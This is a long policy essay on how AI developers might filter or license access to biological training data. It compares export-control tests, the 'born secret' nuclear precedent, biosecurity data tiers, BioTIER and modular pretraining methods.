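**Catch-all controls** depend least on what an item is, because they apply according to its use or user. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses* covers help with any stage of work on these weapons, from design to repair, in any country. CSET explains that an exporter who notices something odd about a sale must resolve the suspicion before going ahead.

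CSET suggests that controls on what Americans do could be useful for AI if officials cannot write clear technical thresholds into a list. But these rules about use do not apply to a developer who does not know, and has not been told by the government, that a project could support the weapons they cover. A company that trains a general model on the whole web is usually in that position.

### Applying the export tests to data and models

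SIPRI suggests applying "required" and "specially designed" to the materials used to build AI by looking for signs of purpose at each stage of a model's development. The labels on a dataset are one such sign. Many arms manufacturers also curate their own training data or commission a proprietary set, which makes the purpose easier to establish.

Looking for signs of purpose helps least with pretraining. SIPRI makes an exception for learning from large unlabelled datasets, which is how language models are first trained. Nobody assembles a web collection to build a weapon, so a test for purpose would find nothing even in a collection that contained every paper that worries biosecurity experts. SIPRI also accepts that off-the-shelf models designed for many uses can end up in military and security systems, so it treats signs of purpose as an aid to ordinary assessment, not a replacement for it.

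*AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, published in Just Security, argues that American export law already covers what a model produces, because the law depends on what information enables and not on who or what produced it. The Law Reform Institute, with help from an expert who used to classify items for the State Department, tested models from four leading American developers on several categories of weapons. When asked straightforward questions, every model produced information that would probably need a licence in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check whether the information was accurate, so the result shows that models can produce material of a controlled kind, but not how useful it would be.

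Most of what those models learned was presumably public, and public information is generally exempt. Just Security gives several reasons why the exemption may not cover the models' outputs, including that a model can combine scattered public facts into guidance no one has published, and that an answer to one user is not a publication. This makes it hard to filter training data by effect. A definition by effect applies most naturally to a capability, but a filter has to apply it to one document at a time. Each of a hundred papers might pass the test when a reviewer reads it alone, while a model that has learned from all of them can produce something that fails it.

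Effect tests are also slow. Just Security reports that an expert usually needs hours to decide whether a piece of technical information is controlled. At only one hour each, checking the 34.5 million documents that O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed would take more than 17,000 years of full-time work. The article concludes that automated systems cannot make these decisions reliably. They may become more reliable as models get better at reading technical material, but the decision also depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which a classifier cannot find in a training document.

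### Vague standards and stale lists

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, criticise the phrase "reasonably anticipated" in dual-use research policies as a vague standard. These policies had scientists decide whether they could reasonably anticipate that an experiment would make a pathogen more infectious. Bloomfield and colleagues also complain that the government has at times left such judgements to people without the relevant expertise. They compare this with research ethics committees, whose members regularly have to weigh the drawbacks and benefits of studies far outside their own fields. They want rules that leave little room for local opinion, treat like cases alike and save scientists from long debates about which rules apply.

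The objection is strong. Two committees could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same experiment, and the scientist whose project was stopped would have no clear error to point to. The people or models that label examples for a filter can disagree in the same way, and a classifier trained on inconsistent labels will learn some of the inconsistency.

Yet Bloomfield and colleagues use the same phrase. They propose grading biological data on five levels by the AI capabilities it could support, and define every level above the lowest as data "reasonably anticipated to enable an AI system to learn" particular things. To make these definitions by effect less vague, an expert board would turn them into a named list, with objective rules that specify families of viruses, types of data and quantities.

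Defenders of definitions by effect reply that such a list would soon be out of date. Bloomfield and colleagues partly agree, since they want the board to revisit the details regularly. A list can also become outdated without any new pathogen appearing. Their proposal assumes that the most worrying data links a virus's genetic sequence to what the virus does, but some models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. If that approach works well enough in general, the restrictions would apply to the wrong data, and Bloomfield and colleagues say they would have to revise the framework.

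A vague standard causes some trouble every time someone uses it, which could mean hundreds of millions of times in a single filtering run. An outdated list causes no trouble until something new and dangerous appears, and may then fail completely. For sorting web documents in bulk, vagueness is probably the bigger problem, because most text about dangerous biology concerns organisms that scientists have known for decades. For new research data, an outdated list could easily be the bigger problem.

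### Four documents

It is easier to compare the rules by applying them to the same material. Suppose a training collection contains these four documents:

- a newspaper story about an Ebola outbreak, with the number of deaths and an interview with a nurse
- a journal review of Ebola vaccines, including a section on how the virus can evade the immune system
- a laboratory textbook that teaches students to grow and handle viruses, using only harmless ones as examples
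- a dataset that links thousands of virus sequences to measured traits, such as how well each variant infects human cells, and identifies the viruses by database codes

The government rules need some adaptation because they weren't written for sorting text. The rule in the first column below removes any document that names a listed agent. The second rule adapts the 2012 research policy and removes a document if it involves one of the 15 agents, reports one of the seven kinds of result and gives information that someone could directly misuse. The third adapts the "required" test, treating the ability to predict more transmissible viruses as the controlled capability.

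| Document | Agent names | 2012 research policy | "Required" test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak story | Remove | Keep | Keep |
| Vaccine review | Remove | Probably keep | Keep |
| Laboratory textbook | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Sequence-to-trait dataset | Keep | Depends on the virus | Remove |

The name rule does badly here because it removes the two documents that help the public and doctors but keeps the dataset, which is probably the most useful of the four to someone training a model to design viruses. The example slightly understates how well name matching can work, since real blocklists also include technical terms and a developer could look up the database codes. But a name alone doesn't show what a document is for. Applying the control lists exactly as written would be no better, because the Select Agent list governs organisms, toxins and genetic material, and so would leave all four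 documents in.

The 2012 policy clearly excludes the news story, since a death toll is not an experimental result. The vaccine review is harder to judge because it involves a listed virus and discusses immune evasion, but the work has an obvious clinical justification, and reviews tend to summarise findings without giving the methods. An expert would probably keep it, while a classifier might well remove it. The policy probably covers the dataset if the virus is Ebola and some of the variants infect human cells unusually well, but it does not apply if the virus is a coronavirus, even if the measured traits are exactly the same.

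The "required" test gives the most sensible results, but only because the example specifies a precise capability. The textbook resembles techniques A, B and C, which contribute to many products, and the dataset resembles D and E. Under a looser definition by effect, such as "anything that would help someone make a dangerous virus", the textbook would also have to be removed, since a beginner could hardly start without it. Much of the disagreement among people who favour definitions by effect is about how closely the content must be linked to the harm.

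The table has no column for catch-all controls because they cannot sort these documents. Under the related rules on what Americans do, it could be illegal to give any of the four to a known weapons programme, but it would be fine to give them to a hospital. A rule about use could still guide a safeguard that runs later, such as a classifier that sees a user's request, though users can lie about who they are.

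### Mixed forms

Nearly all the rules described here combine names and effects, and how they combine them affects which errors result. The 2012 research policy covered only work that involved both a listed agent and a listed kind of experiment. This kept the work of applying it manageable, because a scientist who used none of the 15 agents could stop after one question, and it exempted harmless projects on dangerous organisms. But the policy missed anything absent from either list. O'Brien and colleagues' weaker filters have the same weakness, because they removed a document only if both the blocklist and the classifier flagged it.

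Export law applies if an item is either on a list or known to be intended for weapons use. The second condition makes up for omissions from the list, but it means exporters have to think about every unusual customer. An equivalent filter would run the effect classifier on the whole collection and remove anything that either the classifier or the blocklist flags. It would miss less, but it would also remove everything that either one flags by mistake.

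Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a definition by purpose determines what is forbidden, while the schedules list the chemicals that governments must declare and let inspectors check. The annex states that the schedules are not a definition of chemical weapons. A new poison is therefore illegal as a weapon from the day someone makes it for that purpose, even if it takes years to be added to a schedule. Of these arrangements, this one is the least affected by an outdated list, because a missing name delays inspection but does not make the weapon legal. A developer could copy it by defining harm in terms of effects and using the blocklist only to find candidates for removal. People could then call a removal a mistake even if the document did match the blocklist.

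A rule can also cover items by name and exempt them by effect, or the other way around. The Select Agent list covers strains by name, but officials exempt a strain if its holder shows that it is too weak to pose a severe threat. The "specially designed" test does the reverse, covering parts by their function and exempting screws and bolts by name. The Australia Group's list covers any gene specific to a listed virus, but it covers a gene from a listed bacterium or fungus only if the gene is a significant hazard or could make another organism more dangerous. Bacteria have thousands of genes, most of them for ordinary life, so a rule based on names alone would have restricted a lot of harmless material.

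SIPRI's recommendations for AI also combine the two approaches. It recommends that governments add entries for specific sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, with technical parameters to make classification easier. It also wants them to state which uses of AI should trigger controls and to explain how they interpret "required" and "specially designed". A pretraining filter might similarly use names to find candidate documents with little computation, judge those candidates by their effect, and exempt listed types of document, such as news reports and patient leaflets. Judging effect would remain the difficult step. At the scale of a training collection, a classifier has to do it, and whoever labels the classifier's examples must first decide what "reasonably anticipated" means.

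## The case for excluding whole fields

A developer who cannot reliably judge the effect of each document can avoid most of those judgements by removing everything in a hazardous field. People who favour this approach accept that most of what they remove will be harmless. They argue that wrongly removing a virology paper makes a model only slightly less useful, while wrongly keeping one could contribute to a pandemic.

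### The removal formula

The argument can be written as a formula. Suppose a document has probability p of enabling a loss L, such as a pandemic, and otherwise has value B to the model's users. The expected value of keeping it is:

(1 − p)B − pL

Removing the document has a value of zero, so removal is better whenever this expression is negative. That happens when:

p > B / (B + L)

The cut-off falls quickly as the possible loss grows.

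| L as a multiple of B | Remove the document if p is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | about 9% |
| 1,000 | about 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.0001% |

If L is a thousand times B, a developer should remove a document that has a 1 in 500 chance of enabling the loss, even though 499 out of 500 such documents would do no harm. A filter can therefore be worthwhile even if nearly everything it removes is harmless.

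A classifier's score measures how closely a document resembles the harmful examples, not p, the chance that it enables a catastrophe. If the scores were values of p, the threshold of 0.0105 that O'Brien and colleagues used would imply a loss about 94 times the document's value. Anthropic's threshold of 0.939 would imply that the document was worth 15 times the loss, which presumably nobody at Anthropic believes.

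### Problems with the formula

A single document rarely determines whether a catastrophe happens. Suppose that ten papers teach the same dangerous step, and that a model trained on one or more of them has a 2% chance of enabling the loss. Removing one paper doesn't lower that chance, because the other nine remain. Each paper on its own therefore has a p of zero, and a developer who applied the formula paper by paper would keep all ten. But if L is a thousand times B, the ten papers together have an expected loss of 20B and an expected benefit of only 9.8B, so the developer should remove them all.

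This is a good argument for deciding about whole fields. But it also makes incomplete removal much less worthwhile, because a filter that catches nine of the ten papers removes most of their value and leaves the whole 2% risk in place.

Judging documents as a group also means adding up their benefits. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed about 34.5 million documents from the main stage of training. If each was worth B, together they were worth about 34.5 million B, so preventing a certain loss of 1,000B would not justify removing them. If removal lowered the chance of a loss L by one percentage point, L would have to be at least about 3.5 billion times B to justify removing them.

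That ratio is less extreme than it seems, since a typical web page adds very little to a model. If each document were worth 10 cents, the loss would have to exceed about $345 million, and a severe pandemic would cost far more. If each were worth $1,000, which might be reasonable for research papers, the threshold would be about $3.5 trillion and the decision would be much closer. These values are invented, but they illustrate how much the decision depends on whether a filter removes mostly web pages or mostly research papers.

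Excluding a whole field probably deprives a model of more information than the sum of what it would lose if each document were excluded separately. If one of ten reviews of a vaccine is removed, the model can learn nearly the same things from the other nine, but if all ten are removed, it may learn nothing about the vaccine.

The size of L is also a guess, and reasonable guesses differ by factors of thousands. With a high enough guess, the formula can justify removing almost anything. If L is a billion times B, for example, the developer should remove anything with more than about a one in a billion chance of enabling the loss, which probably includes introductory biology textbooks.

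Part of the answer is to count protection against catastrophes as a benefit. A paper on how a virus evades the immune system might help an attacker start a pandemic or a vaccine designer stop one. If the paper has probability q of preventing the loss, B includes qL, and the cut-off for removal approaches roughly q instead of zero as L grows. For large L, the decision therefore depends on whether the paper is more likely to cause a catastrophe or to prevent one, and raising the estimate of L does not settle that. People who want to exclude a whole field need a reason to think it would help attackers more than defenders.

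### Developers who left out whole groups of viruses

Some developers of biological AI models have made such exclusions. These models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of prose. Databases often record which organism a sequence came from, so a developer can exclude a whole group of organisms without judging what each sequence could do.

EvolutionaryScale filtered the training data for the publicly downloadable version of ESM3, its protein design model. According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company compiled about four million sequences found almost exclusively in viruses and nearly 190,000 more from organisms on the American Select Agent list. It then removed every training sequence that closely matched any of these, about 10.6 million in total. The exclusion covered viruses in general, including those that don't infect people, but it removed only about 0.4% of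 the data, and the model still trained on 2.78 billion natural proteins.

EvolutionaryScale also deleted 14% of the keywords that users can give the model to describe a protein's function. It was more selective here, generally keeping keywords that also applied to harmless proteins unless they contained a forbidden term.

Evo 2 is a model that predicts and generates DNA. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain that they left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have nuclei, including animals, plants and fungi, so the rule excludes even a virus that infects only tomatoes. The team kept viruses that infect bacteria. It had used the same exclusion for the previous model, Evo 1.

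Arc Institute's announcement, *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025), gives ethics and safety as the reasons for the exclusion. It describes the excluded material as pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms. The paper mentions excluding only viruses, which is a narrower category because many human pathogens are bacteria.

Both developers released their models' weights, so they could not rely on checking users' requests later. Bloomfield and colleagues note that both exclusions also weakened the models on tests involving viruses. The developers chose different boundaries. Evo 2 was trained on viruses that infect bacteria, while ESM3's filter made no exception for them. Excluding a field avoids many decisions about individual sequences, but developers still have to decide where the field ends.

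O'Brien and colleagues also erred towards removing too much, but they built their filter for an experiment, so it is weaker evidence that developers accept the catastrophe argument. They regard better classification as a solvable engineering problem, and they acknowledge that removing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests do not detect.

### Who would miss the knowledge

A wide exclusion is easier to defend if few people need what it removes. Most people who use a language model to write emails or do homework will never ask how to modify a virus. A model with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology would probably meet nearly all their needs, and the few specialists who need more could get it elsewhere.

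O'Brien and colleagues suggest one way to limit what specialists lose when a field is excluded. Their filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous topics when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. A company that controls access to its model could therefore give only trusted users a connection to a database of the removed material. This would not work as a restriction on an open-weight model, because anyone who had the removed papers could put them in the prompt.

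The weakness of this argument is that people often benefit from knowledge they never ask about. Someone who asks a model to build a website may not mention security, but still wants a site that is hard to hack. A model that has learned nothing about attacks may write insecure code without warning the user. The argument works better for a narrow speciality, such as methods for altering particular viruses, than for a field like cybersecurity that affects much ordinary work.

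### Information that is "born secret"

The closest legal precedent for excluding a whole field is the American law on nuclear information. The Manhattan Project developed the atomic bomb under strict secrecy during the Second World War. According to *Security Classification of Information*, Congress continued the project's controls in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and created a legal category called Restricted Data.

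According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the 1954 version of the act covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons. It also covers data on producing "special nuclear material", such as plutonium, and on using that material to generate energy. The only exception is data the government has removed from the category. Unlike most control lists, this law restricts nuclear information by default, until an official releases it.

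Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified", because it is secret from the moment it exists. The media lawyer Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, explained that under this theory the government did not have to show that anyone had classified the information or leaked it. The act required it to show only that the information met the definition and that the publisher had reason to believe someone would use it to injure the United States or help a foreign country. A private citizen who had never seen a secret document could therefore break the law by working out such information and publishing it.

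### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, was a freelance writer who opposed nuclear weapons and thought the public needed to understand them. In *The Holocaust Bomb* (1999), Morland recalls that he began with encyclopedia articles, noticed that their explanations differed, and took a few months to fill in the gaps.

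An editor asked the Department of Energy to check the manuscript's technical accuracy. Officials replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine decided to publish anyway, and the government sued. On 26 March, the federal judge in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979) ordered the magazine not to publish the restricted material while the case continued. He believed that no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

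Warren's reasoning resembled the removal formula. He thought the article could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though it would not let someone build one in a basement, since that required a large industry and many skilled scientists. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but people could later correct that mistake, whereas wrongly allowing it could result in nuclear war. He called this difference the "disparity of risk".

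He also thought the restricted passages had little public value. He found "no plausible reason why the public needs to know the technical details" to debate nuclear policy. Morland and his editors disagreed, believing that secrecy was ineffective and kept ordinary citizens from forming their own opinions about nuclear weapons.

The government accepted that some of the information was already public, but argued that the danger came from combining ideas that nobody had published together before. The magazine later asked Warren to lift the order, partly because two government reports containing important parts of the secret had been on open shelves at the Los Alamos laboratory's library. He refused in a second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (June 1979). He ruled that officials had not put the reports in the public domain by declassifying them by mistake. He also found recent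 newspaper and magazine articles too speculative to count as publication of the secret.

Other people kept publishing. In a letter to a senator, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory identified published sources that revealed the secret, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then described the secret in a letter to another senator. The *Madison Press Connection* (circulation 11,398) printed Hansen's letter in a special edition with a crude diagram, as Time's *Printing atomic "secrets"* reported.

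The Justice Department dropped its case the next day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. An appeals court cancelled Warren's order without deciding whether the "born secret" doctrine was constitutional, and *The Progressive* published the article that November.

### Facts that people can work out for themselves

The order restrained *The Progressive* but could not stop other people from reaching the same conclusions. The attempt at secrecy also gave them a reason to look, and the government's court filings helped confirm that Morland's account was important.

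The usefulness of the secrecy is harder to judge. Warren noted that only five countries had hydrogen bombs 26 years after the first American test, and took this as evidence that the information was not easy to obtain. In a later revision of his essay, Morland noted that there were still only five acknowledged thermonuclear powers, and concluded that the government's warnings had been wrong. North Korea has since claimed to have tested a hydrogen bomb. Both observations fit a simpler explanation, that materials and industrial capacity were larger obstacles than knowledge.

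Biology differs from the nuclear field in ways that affect both sides of the argument. An attacker would not need enriched uranium, so knowledge may be a larger part of the obstacle and more worth controlling. But scientists have published most virology openly, whereas the government created much of the nuclear field in secret laboratories. The Federation of American Scientists foresaw part of this problem in its brief to Warren. It suggested that recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different sources, might someday reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish, but also raise policy questions that the public needed to discuss.

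A newspaper that prints the missing facts can undo a court order but not a pretraining filter, because the developer controls what the model reads. The model may still be able to derive those facts, however, from the remaining training data. Warren gave the example of G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. No reasonable definition of harmful content would have covered that photograph. As models become better at scientific reasoning, developers who want to prevent such deductions will have to exclude more ordinary science or accept that excluding a field only makes its dangerous facts harder to derive.

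## The case for grading content and licensing access

Excluding a field from training denies it to vaccine designers as well as attackers. Some biosecurity researchers would instead grade content by how much harm it could do, leave the lower grades open, and restrict the higher grades to people whose identity and intended use have been checked. Pharmacies similarly sell aspirin to anyone but stronger painkillers only to people with a prescription.

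### Adding a third option to the removal formula

The removal formula compares only two options, removing content and leaving it open to everyone. Suppose again that some content has a value B and a small probability p of enabling a loss L. If only vetted people can use it, a share s of the benefit remains, because some honest users fail the checks or never apply. A share r of the risk also remains, because some attackers pass. For small p, the options are worth roughly:

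| Option | Value |
|---|---|
| Leave open | B − pL |
| License | sB − rpL |
| Remove | 0 |

Licensing is the best of these when p lies between two cut-offs:

(1 − s)/(1 − r) × B/L < p < s/r × B/L

As an invented example, suppose the loss L is 1,000 times the benefit B, and vetting preserves 90% of the benefit and 10% of the risk. Licensing is then best for content with about a 0.011% to 0.9% chance of enabling the loss. A developer who could only keep or remove content would keep it below about 0.1% and remove it above that, which would be considerably worse than licensing over much of this range.

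The range exists only if s is larger than r, which means vetting has to preserve a larger share of the benefit than of the risk. If the checks stop half of the attackers but put off half of the honest users, licensing is never the best option. The formula also leaves out the cost of running the checks, which could be high.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield and colleagues would apply their five-level Biosecurity Data Level (BDL) framework to a dataset before any developer trains on it. Each level has stricter access conditions than the one below.

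| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Registration and monitoring |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Proof of identity |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect people more transmissible, more severe or harder to treat | Approval of the intended use |
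| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural forms | Screening in advance |

The vast majority of biological data would be BDL-0 and stay completely open. At BDL-1, the host would log who downloads what, limit how much they can take at once, and look for odd behaviour, such as a researcher copying a lot of data the week before leaving a job. BDL-2 would add physical security keys and hidden watermarks that could help officials trace a leaked copy.

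From BDL-3 upwards, scientists would use the data through a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where approved users submit code and receive only results that have passed a check. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way through OpenSAFELY. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that such systems are not yet proven for large AI training runs. They also want the environments to block users from exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data, since a model can contain much of the knowledge in its training data.

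The framework covers only newly created data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* notes that data already on the open web can't be recalled. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that "legitimate researchers should have access" to the sensitive data but that nobody should post it where people can download it anonymously. She also said that developers have to guess which viral data to leave out because no expert guidance exists.

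### Does the data give models the capability?

The BDL framework assumes that a model's capabilities closely match the information in its training data. If a model could learn to design dangerous viruses from harmless data, restricting access to the dangerous data would achieve little. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) offers some support for controlling data, since it predicts that biological AI tools will continue to need large datasets.

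The case also has some experimental support. Some of the researchers who proposed BDL further trained Evo 2, whose developers had left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data, on sequences from viruses that infect people. The model became better at predicting sequences it had not seen, and at predicting which coronavirus variants would escape immunity.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test by researchers at Oxford, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere. They trained protein models of several sizes with and without viral proteins, used them to rank mutations by their effects, and compared the rankings with laboratory results. In the largest model, with 3 billion weights, leaving out viral proteins lowered the average correlation on viral tests by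 0.124 and barely changed the correlation on non-viral tests.

That result fits the assumption, but the effect varied widely between virus families. The correlation fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. At this model size, restricting the influenza sequences would have inconvenienced researchers without removing much of this capability. Both experiments also used plain sequences, which belong in BDL-1, and did not test the data linking sequences to a virus's behaviour, on which the upper levels depend.

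### Lifting the restrictions in an outbreak

Bloomfield and colleagues would remove the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because public health depends on sharing such data quickly. Deciding when an outbreak is significant is difficult. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a University of Virginia academic who admires the framework, applies it to early 2020. Studies of how mutations changed the new coronavirus's ability to enter human cells might well have been classified as BDL-3 or BDL-4.

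Scientists shared the first SARS-CoV-2 genome openly on 10 January 2020, and vaccine companies were choosing candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. An expert panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how far the virus would spread. Even the genome would have been BDL-1 data, so the host would have had to register and monitor everyone who downloaded it.

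An automatic rule would be faster than a panel. For example, it could end restrictions as soon as health authorities confirm that a new virus is spreading between people. But it would open the data when scientists knew least about how dangerous the virus was.

### BioTIER's three sets

Pannu told Axios that the concern behind the BDL proposal was specialised biological models, not off-the-shelf chatbots. Chatbots learn mostly from prose, and *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to grade what chatbots should tell people. The team, nearly all from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, divided biological content into three sets and wrote test questions for each.

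| Set | Content | Who should get answers | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | A very narrow group of topics, such as how to obtain dangerous pathogens or get round biosecurity checks | Almost nobody | 249 |
| Biomedical DURC | Dual-use methods, such as general techniques for engineering viruses | Verified scientists with institutional oversight | 149 |
| Related Biology | Harmless biology, and basic or widely known facts about risky topics | Everyone | 144 |

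Marshall and colleagues recommend removing Catastrophe Avoidance content from pretraining data and having models refuse to discuss it. The only exception is for specially vetted researchers who need to test whether the removal worked. BDL-4, the top of the BDL scale, is more permissive, because any scientist who passes the screening could use the data. The difference is probably due to the content, since a vaccine designer may need to know which mutations make a virus more dangerous but hardly ever needs to know how to evade a supplier's checks.

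Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote the questions, which went through three rounds of review and needed unanimous approval. Ten of the 24 themes in Related Biology are close to the boundary with the restricted sets and are included to define its safe side, much as the harmless half of Anthropic's constitution does for its classifiers. Each question is also labeled by whether it concerns a pathogen on an official control list. A developer could use the labels to keep refusing questions about listed pathogens even when a verified scientist asks, which would combine a list of pathogens with grading by effect.

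The middle set is awkward for developers because a model can help verified scientists with virus engineering only if the material stays in its training data. Only refusals or a safety classifier then keep the knowledge from everyone else, and the 52 models the team tested differed greatly in how often they refused. Training one model for scientists and another for the public would avoid this problem but double the cost of training.

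### Getting several models from one training run

Researchers have developed training methods that avoid most of this extra cost. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve a small part of a network for a sensitive subject and concentrate knowledge of that subject there during training. Developers can then delete that part to produce a restricted model and keep the complete network for trusted users.

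Their method, Selective Gradient Masking, depends on how each piece of training text is labelled:

- For text labelled sensitive, the whole network makes the prediction, but the training software adjusts only the reserved weights.
- For text labelled harmless, the software switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- For unlabelled text, training proceeds normally and can adjust any of the weights.

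The team used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also lacked articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. After biology was removed, the first model was worse at predicting biology text than either comparison model, but better on medicine, chemistry and the environment than the model trained without those articles. The method needed about 5% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

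The method is also less sensitive to missing labels than a filter. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove its ability in Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the number left unlabelled. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have trained on all of it as usual.

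This is probably because the reserved weights learn some Spanish from the labelled examples early on. Those weights then respond most strongly to Spanish text, so they also absorb most of what the model learns from unlabelled Spanish text. But English and Spanish are easy to tell apart. More knowledge would probably leak between virology and the rest of medicine, which share much of their vocabulary.

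Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject alongside the large core of every layer. The layer's output is the sum of whichever parts are switched on:

output = core(x) + m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + …

Here x is the layer's input, each E is a module, and each m is 1 if the operator has switched that module on and 0 if not. The team trained modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language, which stood in for a company's private code. Switching these four modules on or off gives 16 possible models, so an operator could turn on virology for a vaccine laboratory and cybersecurity for a bank.

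A setting controls how often sensitive text also adjusts the core, which was half the time in this experiment. A higher setting makes the model better at the subject when the module is on, but more of the knowledge remains when the module is off.

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with five separately filtered models, one trained without any sensitive subjects and four trained with one each. GRAM gave similar results with a fifth of the training. They measured knowledge of the removed subjects as the fraction of ordinary training needed to reach the same performance. When half of the training text had no labels, this fraction was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for the filtered models, so GRAM removed considerably more of that knowledge.

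These results are promising for licensing, but they come from small models, the largest with 5 billion weights. Both teams measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with anything dangerous. Roland and colleagues also do not know whether the separation would last through the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant.

A more basic problem is that the modules separate subjects, while BioTIER separates degrees of danger within a subject. A virology module would contain both material that a verified scientist may ask about and much of the material that nobody should. Roland and colleagues warn that a clean separation may be impossible when the wanted and unwanted capabilities overlap heavily. Developers could filter out the most dangerous set and put the middle set in a module, but they would need a filter that can tell the two apart.

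### Managed access

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes rules for deciding which users get the fuller version. The report, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological threats, grades specialised biological tools on four risk levels. The check on a user depends on the tool's level and on whether the user receives the whole model or only sends requests to it through an API, a connection to the host's computers.

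| Risk level and example | To receive the whole model | To use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1: predicts whether proteins interact | No check | No check |
| 2: a general model of proteins or genomes, not validated in a laboratory | Identity and affiliation | No check |
| 3: redesigns a virus used in gene therapy | Also a reason to use it | Identity and affiliation |
| 4: trained on dangerous pathogens and new laboratory data about their variants | Also a specific project | Also a reason to use it |

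The host could check identity and affiliation simply by confirming an institutional email address. To check the user's reason for wanting access, it might also hold a video call or look at their publications. To check a specific project, it might read the grant documents or call a colleague. API users face lighter checks because the host can watch for unusual requests and cut off access, whereas anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards and share copies.

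Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures. Anyone can use a version of it through an API, but only users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. The proposal would be a real change for many other tools, because developers typically release specialised biological models with open weights, and even a level 2 tool would no longer be available for anonymous download.

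Vetted users get the most capable versions, so it would make sense for developers to test those most carefully, but at present they do not. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that evaluations of biological risk have concentrated on ordinary public releases and covered trusted-access programmes less consistently.

### Comparison with export licences

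BDL-3 and NTI's level 4 resemble export licences, since both make access depend on what a particular person intends to do.

The closest precedent is the deemed export rule, which treats sharing controlled knowledge in conversation with a foreign colleague as a transfer. This suits chatbots well because a model's answer can also give someone controlled knowledge without anything crossing a border.

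But the deemed-export rule depends on the listener's nationality, so an American colleague could hear the same conversation without a licence. Carter and Butchello's checks depend on affiliation and purpose, which are better guides to whether someone wants to start a pandemic but are easier to fake than a passport. Nationality can be a very imprecise test for AI. The June 2026 order to Anthropic covered foreign nationals' harmless questions as well as dangerous ones. With removable modules, a government could at least confine such an order to the sensitive subjects.

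Carter and Butchello note that export controls can apply to databases that scientists share internationally but do not make public. Those controls usually stop applying once the data is published, whereas the BDL framework would restrict publication itself. The framework would therefore govern academic science much more tightly than export law does.

Licensing each transfer would also be far too slow for a chatbot. An American export licence takes about two months, and a popular model probably gets as many biology questions in a day as officials get applications in a year. Developers would have to vet each user once and then rely on automatic monitoring, so no person would review each request as an export officer does.

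### Small laboratories and poorer countries

The people most likely to fail a check may have good reasons for wanting access. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that tests of legitimacy tend to favour well-known, wealthy institutions over new or poorly funded ones, particularly in the Global South. A virologist at a small clinic in a poor country may have no institutional email address and few publications, yet be the first to see a new disease. In the licensing formula, excluding such people lowers s, but the average may not reflect how much some of them matter.

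Some scientists may also be unwilling to identify themselves. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said researchers might fear funding cuts or intimidation because of what they study. The report also warns that foreign users might have difficulty participating in a platform run by the US government.

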